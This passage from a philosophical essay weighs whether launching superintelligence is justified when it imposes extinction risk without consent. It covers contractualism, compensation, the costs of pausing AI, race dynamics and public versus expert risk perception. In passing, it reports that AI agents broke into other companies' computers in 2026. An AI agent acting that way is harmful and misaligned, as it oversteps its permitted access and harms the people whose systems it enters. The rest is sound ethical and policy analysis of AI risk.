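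Elizabeth Ashford and others reject the ex post version because it would forbid many other ordinary activities. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, makes the more modest case that it is still a live option. Endörfer thinks its demands are well motivated. He suggests that perhaps planners should not route aircraft over people's homes, or set speed limits that are almost certain to kill people, if nobody can compensate the victims.

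### A 10% risk, shared or separate

If everyone shared the benefits of a launch with a 10% risk of extinction, each person could expect 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 more years on Bostrom's figures, compared with 40 if nobody ever launches. Ex ante, a person with average prospects could not object to the launch on the ground of her own life expectancy, but she could object to a ban that cost her 1,220 expected years. Frick discusses mass vaccination, which one can treat as a separate gamble for each child, with the same odds and the same benefit for all. A launch whose benefits reached everyone would be more like that vaccination than like the flight path over Jeb's farm.

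If only one person in ten benefited, Hansson's criterion would forbid the launch, because the other nine would each lose four expected years. Under ex ante contractualism, someone who gets nothing could not insist on a ban, because her loss of four years is much smaller than the 1,220 that each beneficiary would lose if the launch were banned. But she could reject this launch in favour of one that shared the medicine, since beneficiaries would lose far less from sharing than from a ban. If sharing were impossible, the contractualist would have to allow the launch, and many readers will count that against the theory.

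The same comparison of alternatives applies to safety. Yunmeng Cai, who also defends the ex ante version, holds that people can reasonably reject a principle permitting a risk when a similar benefit is available at lower risk. So a developer who could halve the danger with little delay could not justify the risk by citing the figure of 1,260 years.

Long delays are a harder case. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. A young woman who is sure to survive the wait could then expect 10 years plus 95% of 1,400, or 1,340 years, which is 80 more than if the launch went ahead today. A man with five years to live would die before the launch and lose 1,255 expected years. Contractualists compare burdens person by person rather than adding them up, so the man's objection to waiting outweighs the woman's objection to launching now, even if there were a million people like her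 for every one like him. Bostrom reaches a similar preference for speed by giving extra weight to people who are worse off.

Ex post, the result depends on whether people share a risk or face it separately, even though this makes no difference to any one person's odds. For example, the result for a shared 10% risk of death differs from the result for an imaginary AI treatment that gives every person a separate 10% risk.

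| | One shared 10% risk | Separate 10% risks |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 10% | 10% |
| Each person's expected remaining years | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| Expected deaths | 800 million | 800 million |
| Chance that nobody dies | 90% | Practically zero |
| People left if the worst happens as expected | None | About 7.2 billion |

Ex ante contractualists have to treat separate and shared risks alike. Endörfer's ex post version does not, because it counts a person's loss in full only when it is nearly certain that somebody will suffer it. With separate risks, about 800 million people are sure to die and each has the strongest possible objection, whereas with the shared risk there is a 90% chance that nobody dies. Endörfer allows that when a loss is not nearly certain to fall on somebody, ex post contractualists might also discount it by its improbability, which would again give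 the figure of 1,260 years.

Strangely, a theory that critics attack for forbidding aeroplanes might permit a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. A defender of the ex post version could lower the threshold, since Endörfer expects disagreement about how close to certainty the chance must be. But lowering it far enough to include every serious possibility would move her towards forbidding nearly everything.

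Her better reply is that contractualists judge general principles rather than single acts. Suppose a principle allowed anyone to launch a new system if its risk of extinction was no more than 10%. If the risks were independent, the chance of extinction would reach 90% after 22 launches and approach certainty with more, so everyone could reject the principle. A principle that permitted only one launch by one body would escape this argument, but its defenders would need to explain who may use the permission.

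Endörfer accepts that ambulances may break traffic rules, even though they sometimes kill pedestrians, because more people would die if ambulances had to drive slowly. The lives at stake on both sides are comparable, so the choice can depend on how many people would die. Supporters of a launch can likewise reply that disease and ageing will kill far more than 800 million people if nobody launches. This reply works only if a death that AI might have prevented counts as much as a death that AI causes.

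### Compensation with no survivors

Kumar thinks a principle that permits flying should also require airlines to take proper care and to compensate people like Jeb. Endörfer asks whether ex ante contractualists can justify the compensation requirement. If full compensation for Jeb's arm is $500,000, an airline following McCarthy's Natural Lottery Rule would pay that sum to anyone hurt. Under direct payment, it would give each of the ten million people fifty cents, which is $500,000 multiplied by the one-in-a-million chance of injury, and the injured would get nothing more. The airline's expected cost is $5 million either way.

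A person who cared only about her expected payment could not reasonably reject the fifty cents, and would prefer that the airline raise it to a dollar. But it would be heartless to tell Jeb, as he lies in his field without an arm, that he has already received his fifty cents. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection, and he thinks only the ex post version can fully answer it.

Endörfer considers the reply that we would have a duty to help Jeb anyway, as we would any injured stranger. But if that help were worth $500,000, the ex post version would permit flying too, and the ex ante version would lose its main attraction of forbidding less. If we only took him to hospital, we would still be treating him callously. Another reply is that people dislike risk and would prefer the promise of a large sum to a handful of change. Endörfer answers that most people would give up the promise for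 a high enough payment, perhaps $10,000 each. Paying ten million people that much would cost $100 billion, 20,000 times the expected cost of compensating the injured. He thinks the difference need not matter to a contractualist if enough people share the bill, since each would pay only a little more. That is correct under the rules of the theory, though some readers will take it as a reason to doubt them.

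Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so developers could only pay people in advance, which Endörfer finds callous. Leaving no one to complain surely doesn't improve a developer's moral position, even though no victim would remain to make the payment look callous.

Endörfer regards death as a harm that nobody can compensate. Even for ex ante contractualists, precautions matter more when compensation is impossible. A company can improve the prospects of someone it puts at risk either by making an accident less likely or by reducing how badly off they would be after one. Extinction rules out the second option, so an AI developer would owe more care than an airline does.

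Compensation is possible after smaller disasters, but it may be unaffordable. If an AI accident injured a tenth of humanity as badly as Jeb, paying each victim $500,000 would cost $400 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Endörfer thinks that when compensation is that expensive, ex post contractualists will generally favour prohibition, because those who would have to pay can also reasonably object. A developer could not defend the risk by promising compensation it was unable to pay.

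Compensation would work best if the launch succeeded. Some people would lose their livelihoods to machines while others grew enormously rich, but both groups would be alive, so the rich could compensate the others. Governments could require developers to commit part of their future gains before the launch, while the public still has some power to enforce the agreement.

Payments and good odds would not answer every contractualist objection. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets anyone pull the trigger once on a revolver aimed at a stranger's legs, with five of its six chambers loaded, so long as he pays in full for the injury. Both versions of contractualism condemn the rule, because people can object to how it lets others treat them, whatever the payment. Kumar describes a drunk driver as taking other people's lives into his own hands, and the residents of Chandler had a similar complaint about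 a much more careful driver. By the same reasoning, a person whose life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 1,260 could reject a principle that let a single company decide for her whether to take the risk. She would have much less reason to reject one that gave the decision to a body she could help to elect, question and overrule.

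## Does holding AI back also impose risks on people who did not agree?

If an elected body used its power to stop a launch, some people would die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured, and many of them would never have agreed to wait. If developers need people's consent before they launch, those who impose a pause may need it too.

Bostrom raises the risks of holding AI back in reply to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He writes that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. In his view the world has no safe default, since his baseline already includes 170,000 deaths a day, or some 62 million a year, and he expects the danger from other powerful technologies to grow.

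Nobody has asked the people who would die during a pause whether they accept it. Requiring everyone's agreement would not help, because a healthy person could veto the launch and a dying person could veto the delay, and the world has to do one or the other. A vote could at least ask them both. But people who will die within a year make up less than 1% of the population, so the others could easily outvote them. About 31 million people would also die during a six-month campaign before the vote.

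### What a year's delay costs

A one-year delay loses 62 million lives only if a superintelligence would have saved all of those people and the launch would have gone well. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Even on this highest estimate, a one-year delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

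Bostrom's equations make waiting look deadlier than this, because they give everyone the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year. That would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times as many as his daily figure implies. Suppose safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With his death rate, the best wait under his formula lasts until the risk falls to about 19%. With the actual death rate of about 0.8%, it lasts until the risk falls to about 6%. Today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, which would shorten the wait somewhat. Still, from a starting risk of 20%, the best wait would be closer to a decade than to his eight months.

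By the same formula, however, someone who expects to live one more year does better with an immediate launch at any risk below about 90%. A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting a year, so she does better to wait for now if research is still making the launch safer. Bostrom's argument therefore applies most strongly to the terminally ill, and any reply has to be one that could be given to them.

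### Harming people and letting them die

Many philosophers think it is worse to harm someone than to let harm come to them. Philippa Foot compared two rescues. In one, rescuers driving to save five people from the rising tide cannot also save one person who needs help elsewhere. In the other, one person is trapped on the road, and the rescuers can reach the five only by driving over him. One person dies in both cases, but most people think only the first rescue is permissible.

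A company that launches a superintelligence and kills people has done something like driving over them, whereas one that decides not to launch leaves people to die of diseases it did not cause. So a developer doesn't need anyone's consent to refrain from building, just as a drug company may abandon a research project without asking the patients who hoped for a cure.

The distinction between killing and letting die is less helpful to a government that imposes a pause. If I stay on the beach while a swimmer drowns, I let him die, but if I hold back the lifeguard who is about to save him, I do something much closer to killing him. A government that bans superintelligence is like the person holding back the lifeguard, so it can't defend the ban by saying that it merely did nothing. It could argue that the rescue would endanger other people, since a bystander may block a rescuer's road to protect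 a man trapped on it. The case for a ban then depends on showing that launching superintelligence would wrong the people it puts at risk.

Bostrom could answer that a launch is more like surgery, because nearly everyone it endangers also stands to benefit, while the trapped man gains nothing from the rescue. But even in surgery, a doctor who accepts a patient's refusal only lets her die, while one who operates against her will has wronged her if she dies as a result.

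### Old dangers and new ones

Disease also existed before any AI company, whereas the developers would be creating the risk of an AI catastrophe. This difference affects what people can demand of one another. A dying patient has a strong claim to other people's help, and perhaps a right to try an untested drug, but he has no right to make the whole town take it, even if the results would speed up his own cure.

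This is a good reason to deny that the sick are entitled to a launch, but it will not console them, because heart disease is just as dangerous when nobody caused it. Governments also have some duty to protect people from existing dangers, and we rightly blame one that withholds a vaccine. If Nozick is right that people who forbid an activity should compensate those whom the ban disadvantages, a healthy majority that voted for a pause would owe the sick something, such as far more money for medical research.

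AI risk is also gradually becoming one of the risks people already live with. Bostrom warns that a pause would expose people for longer to the risks of existing AI, some of which more advanced AI could help reduce. Existing AI agents, for example, broke into other companies' computers in 2026. A pause would therefore slow the growth of AI risk but not eliminate it.

### Delays that end and delays that don't

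A society can reverse a decision to delay AI but cannot reverse extinction, which is a strong reason for caution while researchers are still learning how dangerous the technology is. That reason is much weaker for a man with six months to live, because he would die during a one-year pause, and that is as final for him as extinction. He would lose his own life either way, though extinction would also kill his children and everyone else. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out across a population, since young people may equally want an earlier launch for their parents' sake.

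Pauses can also last longer than anyone intended. Bostrom compares the world to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. When the launch date arrives, people may decide to wait a little longer, and do the same at the next date. The people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with decades to spare. He thinks competition would normally prevent endless postponement, but an international body with wide discretion might have no competitors. Computer chips would keep improving during the pause, so when it ended, AI might advance suddenly and more dangerously than if it had never stopped.

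In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at Soares's research institute propose a halt that could last for decades. At the present rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in twenty years. Not all of those deaths would be preventable, but a defender of such a long halt can't treat it as a brief delay that does little harm.

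Scher and colleagues would leave existing AI systems in use and allow smaller new ones, supervising those above a certain size. They admit that the world would still give up some beneficial AI. How much the sick would lose depends on how much medicine can achieve without superintelligence. In an example from Bostrom, if people became confident that within five years medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, a 50-year wait would add no more to their risk of death than a wait of less than ten years does now. Governments that paused AI and invested heavily in such medicine would reduce the harm done by the pause.

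### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Developers also have a defence that doesn't depend on AI curing anyone. They say that if one company stops, a rival will build superintelligence anyway, so the company adds nothing to the danger by continuing. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Häggström quotes Sam Altman saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström also describes how distrust of existing laboratories led to new ones. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. These founders thought the technology too dangerous to leave to others, but each new company increased the competition that made the others afraid to stop.

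Häggström replies that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither made him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody wronged him. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who discussed such cases, held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Similarly, a developer whose system could kill people imposes that risk on them, even if another developer would otherwise have done so.

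A company has a better argument for taking part if doing so reduces the danger. Bernard Williams imagined a laboratory offering George, an unemployed chemist, a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George hates the idea, but if he refuses, a more zealous man will take the job and do the work faster. Someone who judges actions only by their results would probably tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice overlooked George's special responsibility for what he himself does, as opposed to what other people do.

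Dario Amodei defends Anthropic with reasons like those for George to accept. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds, because the risk depends on how people build it. He believes a careful company can lead others to copy its methods, and that Anthropic can make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

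Whether the argument works depends on the size of these two effects. Suppose that without the careful company, its rivals' systems would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. The company's own system adds an independent 2% risk, but its example lowers its rivals' risk to 15%. The total is then

1 − (0.85 × 0.98) ≈ 0.167

or about 17%, and the company has made the world safer. If its presence also makes the rivals hurry, so that their risk falls only to 19%, the total is nearly 21%, and everyone would be better off without it. Outsiders can't observe what would have happened without the company, and its owners have billions of dollars riding on the answer. Even if the answer favours them, it shows only that they reduced the danger, and they would still need some other reason to think that the people exposed had accepted what remained.

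### Why a shared catastrophe may not stop a race

Tan (2026) uses game theory in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* to explain why companies might not hold back even if a mistake would destroy them too. In Tan's model, two rivals each choose when to launch a technology. The first to launch gets nearly the whole prize, but both suffer if the technology causes a catastrophe.

In a simplified example, the prize is worth 100 units, and a launch carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe in which each company would lose 1,000 units.

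| What companies A and B do | Expected result for A |
|---|---|
| Neither launches | 0 |
| A launches, B holds back | (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 1,000) = −10 |
| Both race, with equal chances of being first | (0.9 × 50) − (0.1 × 1,000) = −55 |
| B launches, A holds back | −100 |

If A expects B to launch, A loses less by racing (55 units) than by holding back (100). Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change this, because A would suffer the same harm from it either way. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which companies launch even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

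But if A trusts B to hold back, A does best to hold back too, since it would lose 10 units by launching. Tan cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which similarly finds that cooperation is stable if the loss from a catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first. Tan replies that their model describes companies that have not yet started to race, whereas his describes a race in which each expects the other to speed up. If a catastrophe in the example caused a loss of only 500 units, A would gain 40 by launching while B waited, so trust would not be enough to make A hold back.

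The dispute affects whether a company can excuse launching by saying that someone else would launch anyway. If launching were always in a company's interest, someone else might well launch even if a cautious company held back. In the version with the worse catastrophe, each company's claim that the other will launch is true only because both believe it, so a company can't simply point to its rival. It should also do what it can to show the rival that it would stop if the rival did.

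Tan suggests two ways to remove the incentive to race. Courts or governments could make the company that launches liable for twice its own loss, because a catastrophe harms both companies. Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, but Tan thinks fear of paying for a smaller disaster would still make companies careful, since they can't know beforehand how bad a failure would be. Alternatively, the companies could agree to share the prize. If each received half whoever won, neither would lose anything by letting the other go first, so neither would have a reason to hurry. Sharing the benefits, which fairness seems to require, could therefore also make people safer.

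### What developers have said since July 2026

Developers' own statements help to show whether they are trapped. By late July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but does not ask for a slowdown itself. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further in a personal comment, comparing the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

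In September, Amodei personally called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn much more from current models than they could in 2023. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, followed by an attempt at global coordination. He also said that a slowdown would give the public time to deliberate, and that society "must have a say" in how people use AI. Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

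So much agreement among rivals undermines the claim that coordination is hopeless. One leading developer has said it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if others near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", according to an article in Lawfare. We would expect company A in the example to say this if it preferred a joint halt but did not trust B. But a company risks little by making a conditional promise if it doubts that anyone will meet the condition. According to the same article, uncertainty about competition law also discourages laboratories from cooperating on safety.

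Governments have been less willing. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In China, the Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei had asked for cooperation while also asking for tight limits on China's access to advanced chips.

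The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes another obstacle, which is that a data centre training a dangerous new model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering everyday questions. When governments banned nuclear tests in 1963, they included the tests that others could detect from a distance but left out underground ones. Scher and colleagues think inspection could work for AI, because training the largest models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that governments could locate and monitor, but they accept that the political will is missing.

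The companies have also made some changes on their own. After the July attack by OpenAI's agents, Altman said the company had paused its own model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next major model by at least six weeks, until January, although smaller research would continue. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) places the announcement 11 days after Anthropic's public share sale, which raised $81.3 billion.

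These pauses are evidence against Tan's prediction that smaller disasters will fail to slow the race, but they are short. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If that is right, American companies together could slow down more than they have, and fear of China can't excuse all of their present speed, though it is a better excuse for refusing to stop for years.

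On the same day, Amodei asked Congress for a law that would require independent audits, impose a pause of 60 to 90 days before companies use a new model to develop the next, and let the government block training or releases. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass humans. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios story, reports that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws.

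David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects from the other side. He thinks nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, but that a company winning the race should not be trusted to set its pace. Both have reason to suspect the companies' motives, but neither objection shows that a binding limit would fail. Developers who sincerely want a limit have all the more reason to accept one that somebody else sets.

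Amodei still calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first. Yet he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. Its rivals would presumably carry on, so the danger might be almost as great. His promise makes most sense if a company is responsible for the risk it creates, whatever its competitors do.

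## Is the public's emphasis a sound moral view or a mistake?

Many people naturally think that a company is responsible for the risks it creates and should ask permission before creating them, but these intuitions could be mistaken. Some researchers think lay people bring up consent and fairness mainly because they are frightened, or because they have overlooked what they would lose through caution.

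People who defend the public's emphasis could mean that consent, voluntariness and fairness matter morally, that lay people give them about the right weight, or that these considerations are enough to determine what to do about AI. A philosopher might accept only the first claim, thinking that consent matters a great deal but that frightened people exaggerate its importance, and that a reckless launch would be wrong even if most of the world had voted for it.

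### Fear first, reasons afterwards

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the public's worries about health with those of its own experts. Radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents were among the public's top five concerns, but the experts did not rank either of them. The public worried least about indoor air pollution and radon, which the experts rated as high risks. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein uses disagreements like these to argue that governments should usually follow the experts.

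The public policy scholar Howard Margolis (1997), in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, suspects that people often fear a hazard first and then appeal to considerations such as consent and fairness to defend that fear. Psychologists have linked public concern to 19 characteristics of hazards, including involuntary exposure, lack of control and an unfair distribution of benefits. Their list leaves out how many people a hazard is likely to harm, and Margolis finds it bizarre to suppose that people hardly care about that. He says that people asked why a hazard worries them first answer that it is dangerous and, if told that experts disagree, say they don't trust the experts. The idea that the public means something different by "dangerous" comes up only later.

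Voluntariness is one of Margolis's examples. People tend to think of driving as voluntary and of pesticide residues as forced on them, yet drunk drivers and badly designed roads kill far more Americans than pesticides plausibly do, and even careful drivers can hardly avoid those dangers. Margolis also complains that the list can justify almost any worry. Identifiable victims make a hazard seem worse, but when nobody can identify the victims, people can say instead that scientists don't understand the hazard.

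His own explanation is that people easily miss either the danger of something or the cost of avoiding it.

| | People notice what caution would cost | People don't notice it |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the danger | They weigh one against the other | "Better safe than sorry" |
| People don't notice the danger | "Waste not, want not" | Indifference |

Experts usually see both the danger and the drawbacks of caution because they deal with the subject every day. Lay people can picture one person dying of cancer, but not what a government could have done with a wasted million dollars. If Margolis is right, opinion should change sharply when the drawbacks become obvious. He cites the intense public pressure on Congress to stop a ban on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that regulators had to treat as a possible cause of cancer. Sunstein recounts another of Margolis's examples, in which New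 York parents demanded that schools remove their asbestos, although experts thought the risk was small. The parents turned against the removal when it closed the schools for weeks.

Sunstein adds that the participants in Slovic's studies didn't raise voluntariness or fairness themselves, because the researchers chose the characteristics and asked people to rate hazards on them. In one ranking of 90 hazards, smoking came ninth and marijuana 85th, although people choose both. Sunstein's simpler explanation is that people think smoking kills many more people. He also mentions an experiment in which people chose between two identical items of clothing. Most took the one on the left and said they chose it for its better texture or colour.

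### How well this explanation fits AI

Even if Margolis is right about where people's reasons come from, the reasons could still be good. A woman who is afraid of her neighbour's new furnace may look for an objection and find a sound one, that he never asked her. But Margolis's account does weaken the argument that consent must matter because so many people say it does. The case for consent then has to rest on arguments like Nozick's and Hansson's, which do not depend on how many people find them appealing.

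His examples also count less against the importance of consent than they seem to. People who use saccharin choose to, so someone who cared about consent would have opposed the ban too. The asbestos case is better evidence for Margolis, since the children had no more choice after their parents changed their minds than before. But the parents changed their own decision after learning the drawbacks of removal, and defenders of informed consent recommend giving people the facts and then asking them.

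Other parts of the explanation don't easily apply to superintelligence. Margolis says that sharp disputes between experts and the public almost always concern risks far too small for people to notice in ordinary life, and mentions the EPA's standard of one in a million. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 5% for an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Even if only a tenth died, an average person's risk would be about 0.5%, or 5,000 times that standard. Sunstein's advice to follow the experts also assumes that they broadly agree, which AI experts do not. Sunstein notes that toxicologists who work for industry are much more optimistic about chemicals than their colleagues elsewhere, so it would matter which experts a government followed.

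Voluntariness is less arbitrary here too, since some shoppers can avoid pesticides but nobody can avoid the risk of extinction.

Margolis's table also applies to developers. Someone who spends every day thinking about cures may see the harm of delay clearly but give too little thought to the danger. Bostrom's and Jones's calculations are useful because they include both.

Sceptics can still argue that people handle small probabilities badly. Marginal Revolution's *Overreaction to fearsome risks* (2009) quotes a paper in which Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser describe "probability neglect", the failure to distinguish a likely disaster from an unlikely one. A voter who is equally alarmed by a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a 10% chance is making this mistake, since the second is 100,000 times as likely.

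It can be reasonable to refuse to treat a small chance as zero. Hansson imagines checking a revolver, concluding that it is empty, and saying that he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he could sensibly refuse, because a mistake could now kill him. A lay person who accepts that a chatbot has passed its safety tests may likewise want much stronger evidence before a company launches something that could kill her.

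### Would people refuse the trade in reverse?

People may also simply prefer what they are used to. Many believe that natural things are safer than man-made ones, which Sunstein counts among the public's mistakes, and ageing is natural. Philosophers sometimes test for status quo bias by reversing the choice.

Suppose people could already expect to live another 1,400 years on average, and humanity faced a single 1% risk of extinction. A government could remove the risk, but only by cutting everyone's remaining life to about 40 years. Hardly anyone would want it to. Yet Häggström expects most people to refuse the opposite trade, a 1% risk of extinction in return for those very long lives. Someone who rejects both trades seems to favour whatever she already has.

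The test does more damage to the view that 1% is obviously too much to risk for a much longer life than to the demand for consent. If the government in the example shortened everyone's life without asking, people would object to that too, even though it would make them safer from extinction. So a person can insist on being asked about the trade in either direction, and bias towards the status quo doesn't explain why she does.

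### Two questions about every risk

Slovic and his allies think the experts are answering too narrow a question. He holds that the public has a "rival rationality" that deserves respect, and that there is "wisdom as well as error" in its attitudes. The philosopher Sabine Roeser, who quotes the second phrase in *Ethical intuitions about risks* (2007), distinguishes judging how large a risk is from judging whether it is morally acceptable. She agrees that intuitions are a bad guide to a risk's size, but thinks they are legitimate and perhaps unavoidable when people judge its acceptability.

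Shrader-Frechette (1991), in *Risk and Rationality*, similarly divides experts' work into identifying a hazard, estimating the harm it could do and then evaluating whether society should accept it. She grants that many lay people know little science, but argues that their evaluations of risk are often more rational than experts and governments have recognised. She is concerned with risks that society imposes, not those that people choose, such as drinking diet drinks. In New Jersey, for example, citizens took officials hostage after being shut out of decisions about a hazardous waste site near their homes. People in this position could know the risks exactly and still resent their exclusion, though industry often attributes such protests to ignorance.

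Expert evaluations were not very consistent either. Shrader-Frechette reports that American safety rules for cars were based on spending $30,000 to save a passenger's life, while rules for the steel industry were based on spending $5 million to save a steelworker's. Differences in measured danger don't explain a ratio of more than 160 to one. Either the officials were inconsistent or they thought some lives had a stronger claim to protection, which is a moral opinion.

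Roeser has since argued, in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, that fear, sympathy and compassion help people notice matters such as fairness and autonomy that technical analyses overlook. Roeser (2019) adds that science and statistics must inform these emotions, or people will neglect probabilities. That answers part of Sunstein's worry, but emotions are more reliable when a person can see the whole situation, such as a child locked in a hot car, than when she sees only part of it. With AI, indignation at being endangered without permission favours restraint, and compassion for a dying man may favour speed. Both feelings draw attention to something important, but neither shows how to weigh one against the other.

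The public's emphasis can also be defended on democratic grounds. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) criticise Sunstein's proposal to protect regulators from public fears, arguing that cultural values shape which risks people fear. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) hold that values influence experts too, and that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions as errors of reasoning. Sunstein (2006) replies in *Misfearing* that cultural differences in fear largely result from such errors, since people absorb beliefs from those around them.

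Both sides could be right about different people. Someone who believes her friends when they say a vaccine is dangerous is mistaken, however sincerely she holds her values. But democracies don't make citizens prove that they reasoned well before they vote. *Fear of Democracy* also suggests that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that cost-benefit analysis keeps divisive cultural quarrels out of the law. This is a serious reason for letting experts set the limit for arsenic in water, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether to risk everyone's life, because a decision of that size could hardly avoid a quarrel about values.

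### Which beliefs can evidence correct?

Sunstein accepts that consent and fairness have some moral importance. He calls experts who look only at the number of lives "genuinely obtuse", and thinks it reasonable to give special attention to dangers that are hard to avoid or that mainly threaten children. He wants policy to follow people's values if they still hold them after reflection. The dispute is therefore mostly about how much of the public's emphasis comes from values and how much from factual mistakes.

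| What a lay person might say | Kind of belief | How well it stands up |
|---|---|---|
| "Without superintelligence we would be safe." | Factual | False, since about 170,000 people die every day |
| "AI will probably kill us all." | Factual | Disputed among experts |
| "AI has nothing to offer me." | Factual | Doubtful, though nobody can promise that new medicine would reach her |
| "I can't avoid this risk, and nobody asked me." | Factual | True for nearly everyone |
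| "We should accept no risk at all." | Mixed | Mistaken if she thinks a world without risk is possible |
| "Nobody may gamble with my life without asking." | Moral | Evidence cannot refute it, but it needs limits to allow ordinary life |
| "People who share the danger should share the gains." | Moral | Evidence cannot refute it, and Hansson gives reasons for it |

Correcting the factual errors would change some people's minds about a launch, probably in some ways that logic doesn't support. Sunstein describes studies in which Slovic and his colleagues told people about the benefits of something, and people then thought it less risky, although they had learned nothing about the risk. A company that advertised miracle cures could therefore lower the public's estimate of the chance of extinction without making anything safer. The sceptics' findings are as much a reason to distrust public enthusiasm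 for a launch as public fear of it.

Moral beliefs can be mistaken too. In *Moral Heuristics and Risk*, Sunstein (2010) argues that everyday morality consists largely of simple rules that work well for the problems they grew out of but fail when people apply them too widely. "Ask before you endanger someone" works well between neighbours, but it may fail when eight billion people have to be asked and some of them will die while they wait. Expected-value analysis may have the same problem. Adding up deaths works well for seat belts because car crashes are frequent, but an extinction would happen only once. Neither rule grew out of experience with choices like this one, so its success elsewhere is limited evidence that it will work here.

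Even someone with all the right values would need to know roughly how large the danger is, whether narrower medical systems could provide the cures, and how quickly safety research is advancing before deciding about AI. If most people agreed to a launch with a 50% risk of extinction, that would remove one objection, but launching might still be a terrible decision.

### Putting a price on consent

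Defenders of expected-value analysis can respond that if people care about consent, the analyst can count the lack of it as an extra cost. Sunstein reports that the EPA did something similar in a supplementary calculation for its limit on arsenic in drinking water, raising the monetary value of the risk by 7% because exposure was involuntary and uncontrollable.

Bostrom's simplest model can serve as an illustration, with one addition that he does not make himself. In that model a successful launch gives the average person 1,400 more years instead of 40, a gain of 1,360, and a failed launch costs her the 40 years she had. Suppose the analyst counts a death that someone imposes without consent k times. If x is the chance of extinction, a launch passes when

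1,360 × (1 − x) > 40 × k × x

which means that x has to be below 34 / (34 + k). When k is 1, this is the 97% threshold again. The table also shows the result if a launch would add only 20 years to everyone's life.

| Weight on an unconsented death (k) | Highest acceptable risk if people gain 1,360 years | If they gain 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra weight) | 97.1% | 33% |
| 1.07 (the EPA's increase for arsenic) | 96.9% | 32% |
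| 10 | 77% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 (Starr's factor, taken at face value) | 3.3% | 0.05% |

The calculation can therefore include consent, and a large enough weight makes it very cautious. With the longer lives, the weight k would have to be about 3,400 to bring the threshold down to 1%. But the result now depends almost entirely on the weight, and nobody has a reliable way to choose it. The EPA's figure hardly changes the threshold. Starr's factor changes it greatly, but Otway and Cohen showed that his data give little support for any such number. Nothing in the evidence suggests that lay people have one stable weight in mind either, so it is hard to claim that they give consent the right one.

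The weight also has to be justified by a moral theory. People who die of disease during a delay have not consented to die either. If the analyst also multiplied their deaths by k, k would cancel out of the inequality and the threshold would return to 97%. For consent to change the threshold, she has to give extra weight only to deaths that somebody causes, which means accepting that killing is worse than letting die. Many people who use expected values reject that view.

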